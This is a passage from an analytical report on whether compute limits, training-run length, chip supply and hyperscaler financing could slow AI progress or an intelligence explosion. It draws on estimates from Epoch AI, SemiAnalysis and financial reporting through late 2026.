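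The equation for ideas shows when this happens. If experiment compute is fixed and research labour grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to A^((1−ε)λ − β). It therefore rises with A only if (1−ε) × λ/β is greater than 1. Ho and Whitfill's figures put this value at about 0.3, so the feedback fades. But their figure for algorithmic progress may be too low. With Epoch AI's newer best guess of 10× a year, the value is about 0.7, still below 1. With 50× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it is about 1.1.

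Even without an explosion, using AI systems as researchers would change how algorithmic progress depends on compute. The table applies Ho and Whitfill's figures to a lab with only human researchers and to one with only AI researchers. It assumes that compute for running AI researchers grows as fast as compute for experiments.

| Who does the research | Algorithmic progress if compute grows 3.7× a year | If compute grows 1.9× a year |
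|---|---|---|
| Human staff, growing 2.3× a year | 3.0× a year | 2.0× a year |
| AI systems on the lab's own chips | 6.1× a year | 2.5× a year |

In this model, algorithms improve faster with AI researchers at either rate of compute growth, but their improvement also depends more heavily on that growth. The number of human researchers can grow without more chips, but AI researchers need chips to run on, and those chips are then unavailable for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats compute for AI researchers, for experiments and for training as three separate possible bottlenecks.

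Tom Davidson argues that fixed compute might not stop an explosion in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts with an objection from Epoch AI. In American manufacturing, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even unlimited research labour could make progress only about six times as fast. The table shows this ceiling for other values of σ, and the speed-up from large but finite increases in labour. It assumes that labour and compute start out equally important and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

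| σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | From 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 5× | 6× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 32× | 316× | none |

Davidson thinks σ for AI research probably lies between 0.83 and 1. Estimates from other industries mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, and nobody knows whether they hold for a thousandfold change. Long-run estimates also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Those studies measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI systems doing research would also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one.

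He may understate how much the exact value of σ matters early on. He argues that compute would hardly hold back the first stages of an explosion for any σ in his range. By the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour gives a 32-fold speed-up at the top of that range and a tenfold one at the bottom, though even a tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary.

His most important argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. The number of experiments then grows with the number of researchers, and the condition for an explosion loosens from (1−ε) × λ/β > 1 to λ/β > 1. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.95 is just below that threshold, and 10× algorithmic progress would put the result at about 2.

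This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest training run, better algorithms don't let them run more experiments, because the lab also uses those algorithms to make the largest run more capable. The number of near-frontier experiments then depends only on the lab's chips.

Davidson replies that if this were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. Josephson answers that the leading labs' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to show how a method scales.

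OpenAI's recent history also weakens Davidson's reply. The company's total compute grew about 16-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the training runs behind most of its flagship models barely grew. So OpenAI could run many more experiments at close to the size of its flagship models. Reasoning models arrived and progress sped up during the same years. This doesn't prove that the experiments caused the speedup, but it makes the speedup poor evidence that labs can manage without them. Now that training runs are growing again, each one leaves less compute for experiments of its own size.

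Time may be a tighter limit than compute, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries build on earlier ones. If each experiment takes three months, a line of research gets four rounds a year, however many researchers work on it. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard equation doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so under it an enormous number of researchers would produce an enormous advance immediately. With fixed compute, a lab can finish an experiment in a third of the time only by giving it three times as many chips, which it must take from other experiments. AI researchers could still learn more from each round, stop failing experiments early, or find ways to run smaller ones.

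Scale-dependent methods also weaken the explosion argument. The usual models attribute all past algorithmic progress to research effort. If much of that progress came from training a few good designs at ever larger scale, researchers contributed less, and the models' estimates of λ/β are too high. Few models account for this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, deliberately leaves out shortages of training and experiment compute.

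Despite these disagreements, the two sides give similar odds, and both consider an explosion possible but less likely than not. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. An Epoch AI author who expects strong compute bottlenecks gives about the same event a 15% chance.

### What AI has done for AI research so far

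AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that they had not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end. A Russian news account, iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), gives some of the details. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that staff left entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still mattered most in choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs had gone wrong.

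This fits the idea that a few tasks only humans can do may limit the speed of research. If coding takes a fifth of research time and AI cuts that to almost nothing, research goes only 25% faster until AI takes over other tasks too.

The report's measurements are less conclusive than its headline. DeepMind tracks Gemini's abilities with an internal index of 92 tests. Since April 2026 the index had risen about 30% faster than before, but that difference could easily be chance, so the data are about as consistent with no acceleration as with a modest one. The conclusion also relies on a survey of 12 senior staff. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and more compute.

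Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. He told the Financial Times that advances in self-improvement explained the company's faster pace of development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Both statements could be true, since Google had released several more models in the meantime. But the report is better evidence, because Mint's account includes no measurement to support Kavukcuoglu's remark, and he has an interest in impressing customers and investors.

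Google's experience can't show how AI research would go if compute stopped growing, because the company's compute was growing quickly. Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects. But the iXBT account includes some evidence on whether AI researchers can substitute for experiments. In it, the head of DeepMind's work on self-improvement wrote that progress speeds up when the team refining a model starts asking for time on Argon instead of raw chips. If teams make that choice, they value Argon's work as a researcher more than the experiments they could have run on the same hardware.

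AI researchers might also save compute by choosing better experiments. If they let a lab learn as much as before from half the experiment compute, that would be equivalent to doubling the compute, or about six months of growth at OpenAI's recent pace. A single improvement of that size would speed up progress only temporarily, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. If growth in experiment compute fell from 3.7× to 1.9× a year, efficiency would have to double roughly once a year to make up for it, for as long as the slowdown lasted.

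## How long can training runs outgrow the supply of chips?

Training runs can keep growing 5× a year while chip sales grow only 2.5×, at least for a time, because a run's compute is the product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × duration

Chip makers supply the first two. A lab can raise the other two with the chips it already has, and it can also use a larger share of the world's chips for one run.

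Epoch AI estimated how fast three of these factors grew, using 63 models released since 2018 that were each among the ten largest at the time.

| Factor | Growth per year (80% interval) | Share of the growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50 to 1.91) | 40% |
| Duration | 1.53× (1.37 to 1.71) | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× (1.36 to 1.48) | 27% |

Epoch AI left out the share of peak speed that training runs achieve, because it had figures for only 22 models. Among those, the share rose about 1.1× a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes that training runs achieve 40% of peak speed on average, so even reaching 100% would multiply training compute by only 2.5.

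On Epoch AI's estimate that training runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×), longer runs explain about half of the gap between growth in training compute and growth in chip sales. Dividing the 5× annual growth in compute by 1.4 leaves about 3.6× a year for everything else, which is still faster than the 2.5× growth in chip sales. Most of the remaining gap must come from labs using a growing share of the world's chips for their largest runs. This split is rough, partly because the 5× is an average since 2020, while the 2.5× leaves out the surge in chip sales in 2023. Longer runs would explain nearly the whole gap if the number and speed of chips together grew only 2.4× a year, as they did in the table, but total training compute for those models also grew more slowly, at 4.2× a year.

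Chips can keep getting faster and more numerous as long as the industry can make and pay for them. Training runs can also grow by lasting longer or using a larger share of the available chips, but both of these have limits.

### Why longer runs stop paying

A lab that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and methods of the day it starts. If it waits, it gets better ones but has less time to use them. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise for a lab that has a fixed budget and wants to finish by a fixed date. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length L delivers useful compute in proportion to:

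L × e^(−gL)

The first L is the time spent training, and the exponential is the penalty for starting L years before the finish date, with older technology. Their product is largest when L = 1/g, so the best training run is shorter when technology improves faster.

Epoch AI's update of the calculation assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and that chips deliver 1.35× as much compute per dollar each year. The combined growth rate g is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 a year, and the best length for a training run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). Suppose two labs with the same budget want to finish on 31 December, and one starts on 1 January and the other in mid-April. The second lab trains for 72% as long, but its chips and algorithms together are 1.49 times as good, so it ends up with about 6.5% more effective compute.

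The next table applies the formula to other lengths.

| Length of run | Useful compute by the finish date, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Most of the benefit of a longer run comes well before the 8.6-month limit. Lengthening a run from six months to 8.6 increases its raw compute by 43%, but gives only 6% more useful compute than a six-month run that starts later. A developer could train for a year with little loss, so 8.6 months isn't a sharp boundary.

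If training runs keep getting 1.4× longer each year, they will reach the limit in May 2027, though Epoch AI's 90% interval spans August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute that had been growing 5× a year would then grow about 3.6× a year, unless labs made up the difference with more chips.

The limit on run length depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate from image recognition, equivalent to about 1.7× a year, and got 1.2 years for the same scenario. With Epoch AI's newer best guess of 10× a year, the formula gives only 4.6 months, which the trend in run length would have passed in 2025. That is probably too short, because the 10× includes post-training improvements, which a lab can apply to a model whose pre-training began long before. If slower compute growth cut algorithmic progress to 2× a year, the best length would rise to about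 12 months, and the longer runs would soften the slowdown a little.

Labs can also add new chips during a run, which gives them less reason to wait for a bigger budget. Sevilla and colleagues originally calculated that a lab with a growing budget should train for 6.5 months if it can't add chips during the run. In May 2026, they added a calculation for a lab that can, and found that the best length is 10.2 months.

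Renting chips could change the result much more. A lab that could rent any number of chips for any period would wait until just before its deadline, then train very briefly on a huge number. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, but OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so it keeps the same chips for years, as an owner would.

Developers don't seem to choose the length of training runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a forum post from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, examined 95 training runs. The runs used chips that were on average two and a half years out of date. Longer runs did not use worse hardware than shorter ones in the same year, though they would have if labs were trading hardware quality against run length. The post also pointed out that chips keep their value after a run ends, which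 the model leaves out. Still, the longest run in the data lasted six months, within most of the limits that Sevilla and colleagues had calculated. An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mainly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

Competition may already be keeping runs short. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*) that pre-training Anthropic's Mythos took about two months, while the trend in run length implies about six months for 2026. The trend may not have broken, because Patel's figure excludes reinforcement learning and is one analyst's remark about one model. If it has broken, longer runs have already stopped contributing to growth, but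 labs have more room to lengthen them later.

### Compute a lab can move only once

A lab can also enlarge its training runs by taking chips from other work. According to Patel, the labs use about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the models they release, and 40% for inference. If a lab with that split moved half of its inference compute to development, development's share would triple from 10% to 30%, enough to sustain growth of 5× a year for about eight months. Moving all of the inference compute would allow fivefold growth, enough for one year, but leave no chips to serve customers. After that, the lab would need new chips to enlarge its training runs further.

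The final training run usually uses only a small share of a lab's chips. Patel estimated that Mythos's pre-training used under 200 megawatts, while Anthropic had about 1,400 megawatts at the end of 2025, according to an OpenAI memo. If Anthropic had used all of it for 8.6 months, it could have performed about 30 times as many operations as in Mythos's pre-training, equal to just over two years of growth at 5× a year. But it would have had to halt its experiments and shut down its products.

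The chips would also have had to work together. Anthropic's chips are spread over several sites and come from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Patel says that training across sites is hard. Single sites have been large enough so far. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned AI supercomputers consistently had about ten times the computing speed that the largest training runs needed, although their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

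Patel expects labs to devote more of their compute to research and training over time, even as inference becomes more profitable. He thinks the shift began in mid-2026, because Anthropic kept adding compute while its revenue growth stopped accelerating. That is weak evidence, since customers buying less or a lab holding back its best models could have the same effect on revenue. His interviewer pointed out that if a lab had 20 gigawatts and could earn $100 billion a year from each, moving 10% of its compute out of inference would cost it $200 billion a year in revenue. At OpenAI, the share of compute going to research and training fell between 2024 and 2025.

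### How much of the world's compute the leading labs use

The largest reserve of chips that training runs could draw on is outside the leading labs. In May 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, models from smaller developers, and AI for images, biology or robotics.

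Epoch AI's estimates from September 2026 put OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic at 1.19 million. Together that is 18% of the world's working compute if new chips take one quarter to install, and 24% if they take two. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) brings the total to about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51%.

You gives an example of how long the leaders can keep outgrowing everyone else. Suppose the top two labs have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a factor of 4/3 a year, so it doubles in log 2 ÷ log (4/3), or 2.4, years and reaches 80% in 4.8 years. The result depends heavily on how fast the world's total grows. The total tripled in 2025, but if chip sales keep growing 2.5× a year, its growth will gradually fall towards 2.5× as well. The table shows both cases.

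| Years from now | Top two labs' share if the world's compute grows 3× a year | If it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100%, so impossible |
| 5 | 84% | impossible |

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, using data from late 2026, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the labs had benefited fully from the 49% yearly improvement in compute per dollar of chip spending, their compute would be growing faster than their spending, at about 6× and 4.5× a year. But they rent chips, and by May 2026 the hourly rental price of a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. The labs' spending was still growing much faster than capital expenditure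 at the hyperscalers, which own most of the chips and were increasing that expenditure only about 1.7× a year.

In a newer estimate, Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026, and that contracts already signed would give them 40% to 50% in 2027. He expected each to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from 2 gigawatts or less at the start of the year.

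If yearly additions keep growing 2.5× a year from about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, these percentages imply that the two labs' share of the world's total compute would rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to about 26% at the end of 2026 and 38% at the end of 2027. Their combined compute would grow about 4× in each of those two years, so Patel's figures imply almost the same path as You's example. The two sources aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis data in some of its estimates.

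The starting figures are uncertain because OpenAI has disclosed its capacity only in gigawatts: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how researchers estimate the number of chips from this capacity, assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched Nvidia's sales in each period. The researchers think the gigawatt figures most likely cover only computing equipment. If the figures also include cooling and other overheads, OpenAI had fewer chips than estimated.

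A second method uses OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. It gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the first result, but 506,000 instead of 384,000 for the end of 2024. By this method, OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2× in 2025, barely faster than the world's. The spending method has wider error bars, and Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly. But You's example depends on the difference between 4× and 3× growth, and an error of this size in one year's figure could remove most of that difference.

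Anthropic's number is even less reliable because it rests on the memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, which could help explain the gap. Its total also includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models, while OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI models. Epoch AI thinks including or excluding these chips could change either company's figure by 10% to 25%.

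OpenAI and Anthropic also have to persuade other companies to give up compute. Cloud companies have already committed much of theirs under long contracts, and Google and Meta have profitable uses for their own. But the two labs can offer high prices. Patel estimates that a megawatt usually rents for $10 million to $15 million a year, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. SpaceXAI has already rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Patel thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute in 2028. They could afford that only if their revenue per megawatt kept rising, and he doubts it would if regulation or safety concerns stopped them from releasing their best models.

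While the leading labs' compute grows 4× a year, their training runs can grow at the same rate without running for longer or forcing cuts to other work. As the labs' share of the world's compute nears its ceiling, their compute growth must slow towards that of the world's supply, which is heading for 2.5× a year. Staying at 4× would then require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year.

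## Can the money keep growing?

Five companies pay most of the up-front cost of AI compute: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, known as the hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They buy the chips, build the data centres and rent part of the capacity to labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay with income from customers and money from investors. Until recently the hyperscalers could cover their spending from their profits on advertising, online shopping and software, but now they also need money from lenders and shareholders.

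### What the builders spend

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. The yearly totals below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* and are close to other counts of the five hyperscalers. The 2026 total includes a forecast for the end of the year. The last column multiplies the growth in spending by 1.49, the yearly gain in compute per dollar.

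| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Growth in spending | Implied growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 | | |
| 2024 | 241 | 1.6× | 2.3× |
| 2025 | 416 | 1.7× | 2.6× |
| 2026 | 777 | 1.9× | 2.8× |
| 2027 (forecast) | about 1,100 | 1.4× | 2.1× |
| 2028 (forecast) | about 1,200 | 1.1× | 1.6× |

For 2024 to 2026, the last column is close to the observed growth in chip sales of about 2.5× a year, even though capex also covers ordinary servers and Amazon's retail business. Spending has to grow about 1.7× a year to keep chip sales growing at that rate.

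*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The forecasts they have given investors for the full year add up to $720 billion to $740 billion. These figures leave out Oracle but include finance leases, which let a company take equipment now and pay for it over several years. Microsoft lowered its own forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion in October, but only because other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

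Forecasts of spending in 2027 vary mainly because they count different companies. ICICI Bank expects the five hyperscalers' spending to rise from $729 billion to $1.07 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026). Citi's forecast of $801 billion, reported in TradingPedia's *AI Infrastructure Drives Hyperscaler Spending* (2026), covers only Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and is 1.4 times what those three plan to spend in 2026. TrendForce counts nine companies, four of them Chinese, and expects a 60% rise to over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. S&P Global Ratings adds SpaceX to the five hyperscalers and forecasts more than $1.3 trillion, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's summary of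 a Financial Times report.

The forecasts are nearly flat after 2027, and ICICI expects only $1.21 trillion in 2030. This is weak evidence that spending will level off, because analysts have a poor record of forecasting it even one year ahead. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January 2026 to $730 billion in July, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). TechRadar's *US hyperscalers set to spend nearly $1.2 trillion in just three years* reported an October 2025 forecast of $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2027 combined, which the hyperscalers will pass by the end of 2026.

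### From profits to borrowed money

A company's operating cash flow is the cash its business brings in before it invests. *Free cash flow* is what remains after capex, which the company can save or give to shareholders. ICICI found that capex took a little over a third of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow between 2018 and 2021. By 2026 capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, so in June Epoch AI projected that capex would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter.

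In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies took in $542.9 billion and spent $556.9 billion, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011, Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*. Third-quarter free cash flow was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta. Among the big four, only Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion. Alphabet went into deficit two quarters earlier than Epoch AI's trend lines projected, and Meta a year earlier, though a European fine and a stock of chip systems awaiting sale lowered Alphabet's figure.

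All five companies are still profitable. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion for the same quarter, at its highest margin ever. Profits look better than cash flow because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, which Alphabet puts at six years for servers. Most of the equipment bought in 2026 has yet to reduce profits. If all five companies spend 65% on servers and networking and 35% on data centres, as Alphabet does, and the data centres last 20 years, the 2026 purchases will reduce their combined future profits by nearly $100 billion a year.

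The companies first freed up cash by cutting share buybacks. Alphabet and Meta spent $66.5 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. Amazon had stopped in 2022. Across the five companies, buybacks fell 83% to $13.6 billion, so little is left to cut.

The five companies now rely on borrowing to keep increasing their spending. They issued $88 billion of new bonds in three months of autumn 2025, according to *AI-Spending War and AI-Debt Pile-Up Could Squeeze Share Buybacks* (Richter, 2025). In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon alone raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, while Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares. Some of the borrowing is hard to see. Meta kept the debt from one $27 billion bond sale off its balance sheet by having a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital borrow the money,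 then agreeing to lease the computing power in four-year terms.

ICICI estimates that companies will issue $489 billion to $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, compared with a little over $2 trillion of bonds from all US companies with good credit ratings. It warns that AI borrowing now exceeds the US government's net sales of 20- to 30-year bonds. That comparison overstates the pressure on the long-term bond market, because it seems to count AI debt of every maturity, and only 23% of the hyperscalers' bonds are in the longest maturity category.

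The hyperscalers' need for outside money depends heavily on how fast their spending grows. The next table starts from rounded 2026 estimates of $770 billion in spending and $750 billion in operating cash flow, and assumes that cash flow keeps growing 29% a year, as it did in the first nine months.

| Growth in spending | Shortfall in 2027 | In 2028 | In 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× a year | $0.1 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
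| 1.7× a year | $0.3 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

If spending grows 1.4× a year, the hyperscalers' shortfall in 2029 will be about as much as the whole AI industry is borrowing in 2026. At 1.7× a year, the shortfall would be twice that in 2028, and in 2029 it would exceed the value of all the bonds that US companies with good credit ratings now sell in a year. On these numbers, there is enough money for compute purchases to grow about 2.1× a year until at least 2029, but 2.5× a year only until about 2028. Faster growth in cash flow, which includes AI sales, would allow this growth to last longer. Matching the leading labs' growth of 4× a year would take about $2 trillion of spending in 2027, which is more than the hyperscalers could fund.

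Shareholders have already begun to resist the spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its third-quarter results, the worst day in its history, and the company lost $500 billion of market value (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom*). Amazon's fell about 7%. Investors were reacting partly to spending and partly to disappointing revenue from Google's search and Amazon's advertising. Microsoft's shares, however, rose about 4%.

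Of the five companies, Oracle has changed course the most. It is the weakest of them, with $125 billion of debt, and in its last fiscal year it spent $55.7 billion on capex but brought in only $32 billion from operations. In October it told investors that capex would peak in this fiscal year and the next, which ends in May 2028, and then decline. It also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of further outside money through fiscal 2030, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. Its shares rose more than 8%. Meanwhile, udn's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that new data centres will add 7 gigawatts to Oracle's capacity, bringing the total above 10. The other four companies have announced no such peak in capex, and Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all say their spending will rise in 2027.

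### How lenders pay for compute that labs rent

Lenders also finance capacity for the labs directly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. For the chips, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can have the chips sold if Anthropic stops paying.

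Broadcom, which earns more when customers use more TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of this debt, up to a limit. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion of debt is paying for five data centres, and Google is guaranteeing part of the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The Information, introducing a discussion with executives from three smaller cloud companies, described capital as the main bottleneck. Both may be right, since a lab backed by Broadcom or Google can borrow on terms a small cloud company can't get. But a guarantee from a supplier only moves the risk to that supplier. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of systems for frontier labs by 2028. At the first deal's price, that would cost up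 to $700 billion, and Broadcom's guarantees would have to grow about twentyfold if it backed the same share.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The labs' revenue has so far grown about as fast as their spending on compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) puts the two labs' combined annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

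When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share. This difference explains why some outlets reported nearly $70 billion of annualised revenue for OpenAI in September when the company's own method gave about $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026).

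The OpenAI results below are from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, and OpenAI's commitments are from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's figures are from its stock-market filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
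| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | about 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.6 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for compute | about $750 billion by the end of the decade | $895 billion |

OpenAI's growth then stopped, at least for a while. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. That was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, largely because customers were lukewarm about its GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would cover three years of losses at the third-quarter rate. But its compute commitments, spread over four years, come to nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. Investors have become a little more cautious. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue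 target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports that OpenAI is now seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic's finances are much stronger. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter, when its revenue more than doubled from the first. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. The shares briefly fell below the offer price, but by early December they were 45% above it. But the offering raised less than a tenth of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that the company will need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup that spending, and that it could struggle if demand for its coding tools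 is close to saturation.

### What a trillion dollars of equipment must earn

Suppose the industry spends $1 trillion, with 65% going on servers and networking and 35% on buildings that last 20 years. Suppose also that the owners need a return of 8% a year, roughly what lenders charged for the riskier parts of Anthropic's expansion. To recover an outlay K over n years with a yearly return r, the owner needs this payment every year:

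K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. At that price, a trillion dollars would build 26 gigawatts, which would cost $24 billion a year to run. If the servers last six years, the payments are $141 billion a year for servers and $36 billion a year for buildings. With running costs, the total is about $200 billion a year.

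Customers have to pay more than that, because labs and cloud companies also have to cover staff and research and make a profit. The margin in the table is the share of customers' payments left after the cost of buying and running the equipment.

| Servers last | No margin | 25% margin | 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $200 billion a year | $267 billion | $400 billion |
| 4 years | $256 billion | $341 billion | $511 billion |
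| 3 years | $312 billion | $415 billion | $623 billion |

One estimate cited by You and Bye has the whole market for generative AI approaching $200 billion a year. That would just cover the bare cost of $1 trillion of equipment, and the hyperscalers will have spent $1.2 trillion over 2025 and 2026. Not all of that spending is for generative AI, though, and estimates of AI revenue leave out what Meta and Google earn by using chips to choose posts and advertisements.

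The revenue needed to cover the spending rises as the spending continues. If the hyperscalers spend $1 trillion a year and servers last six years, they will eventually have six years' worth of equipment to pay for, at a cost of at least $1.2 trillion a year before any profit. Starting from $200 billion, AI revenue would pass that in less than two years if it grew 3× a year, but would take more than four years if it grew 1.5× a year.

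### Whether it is a bubble

*AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) compares the spending to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to buy a company and hope its income will cover the debt. Dubach cites a calculation by David Cahn, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, that the industry needs $600 billion in yearly revenue to justify its infrastructure, while it was earning $50 billion to $100 billion. Dubach adds that AI revenue covers only about 15% of capital spending on AI.

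The 15% figure overstates the gap because it compares one year's revenue with the cost of equipment that will generate revenue for several years. Revenue has also at least doubled since Dubach's sources measured it. In the table above, a trillion dollars of equipment has to bring in as much as $600 billion a year only if servers last three years and half the revenue is margin.

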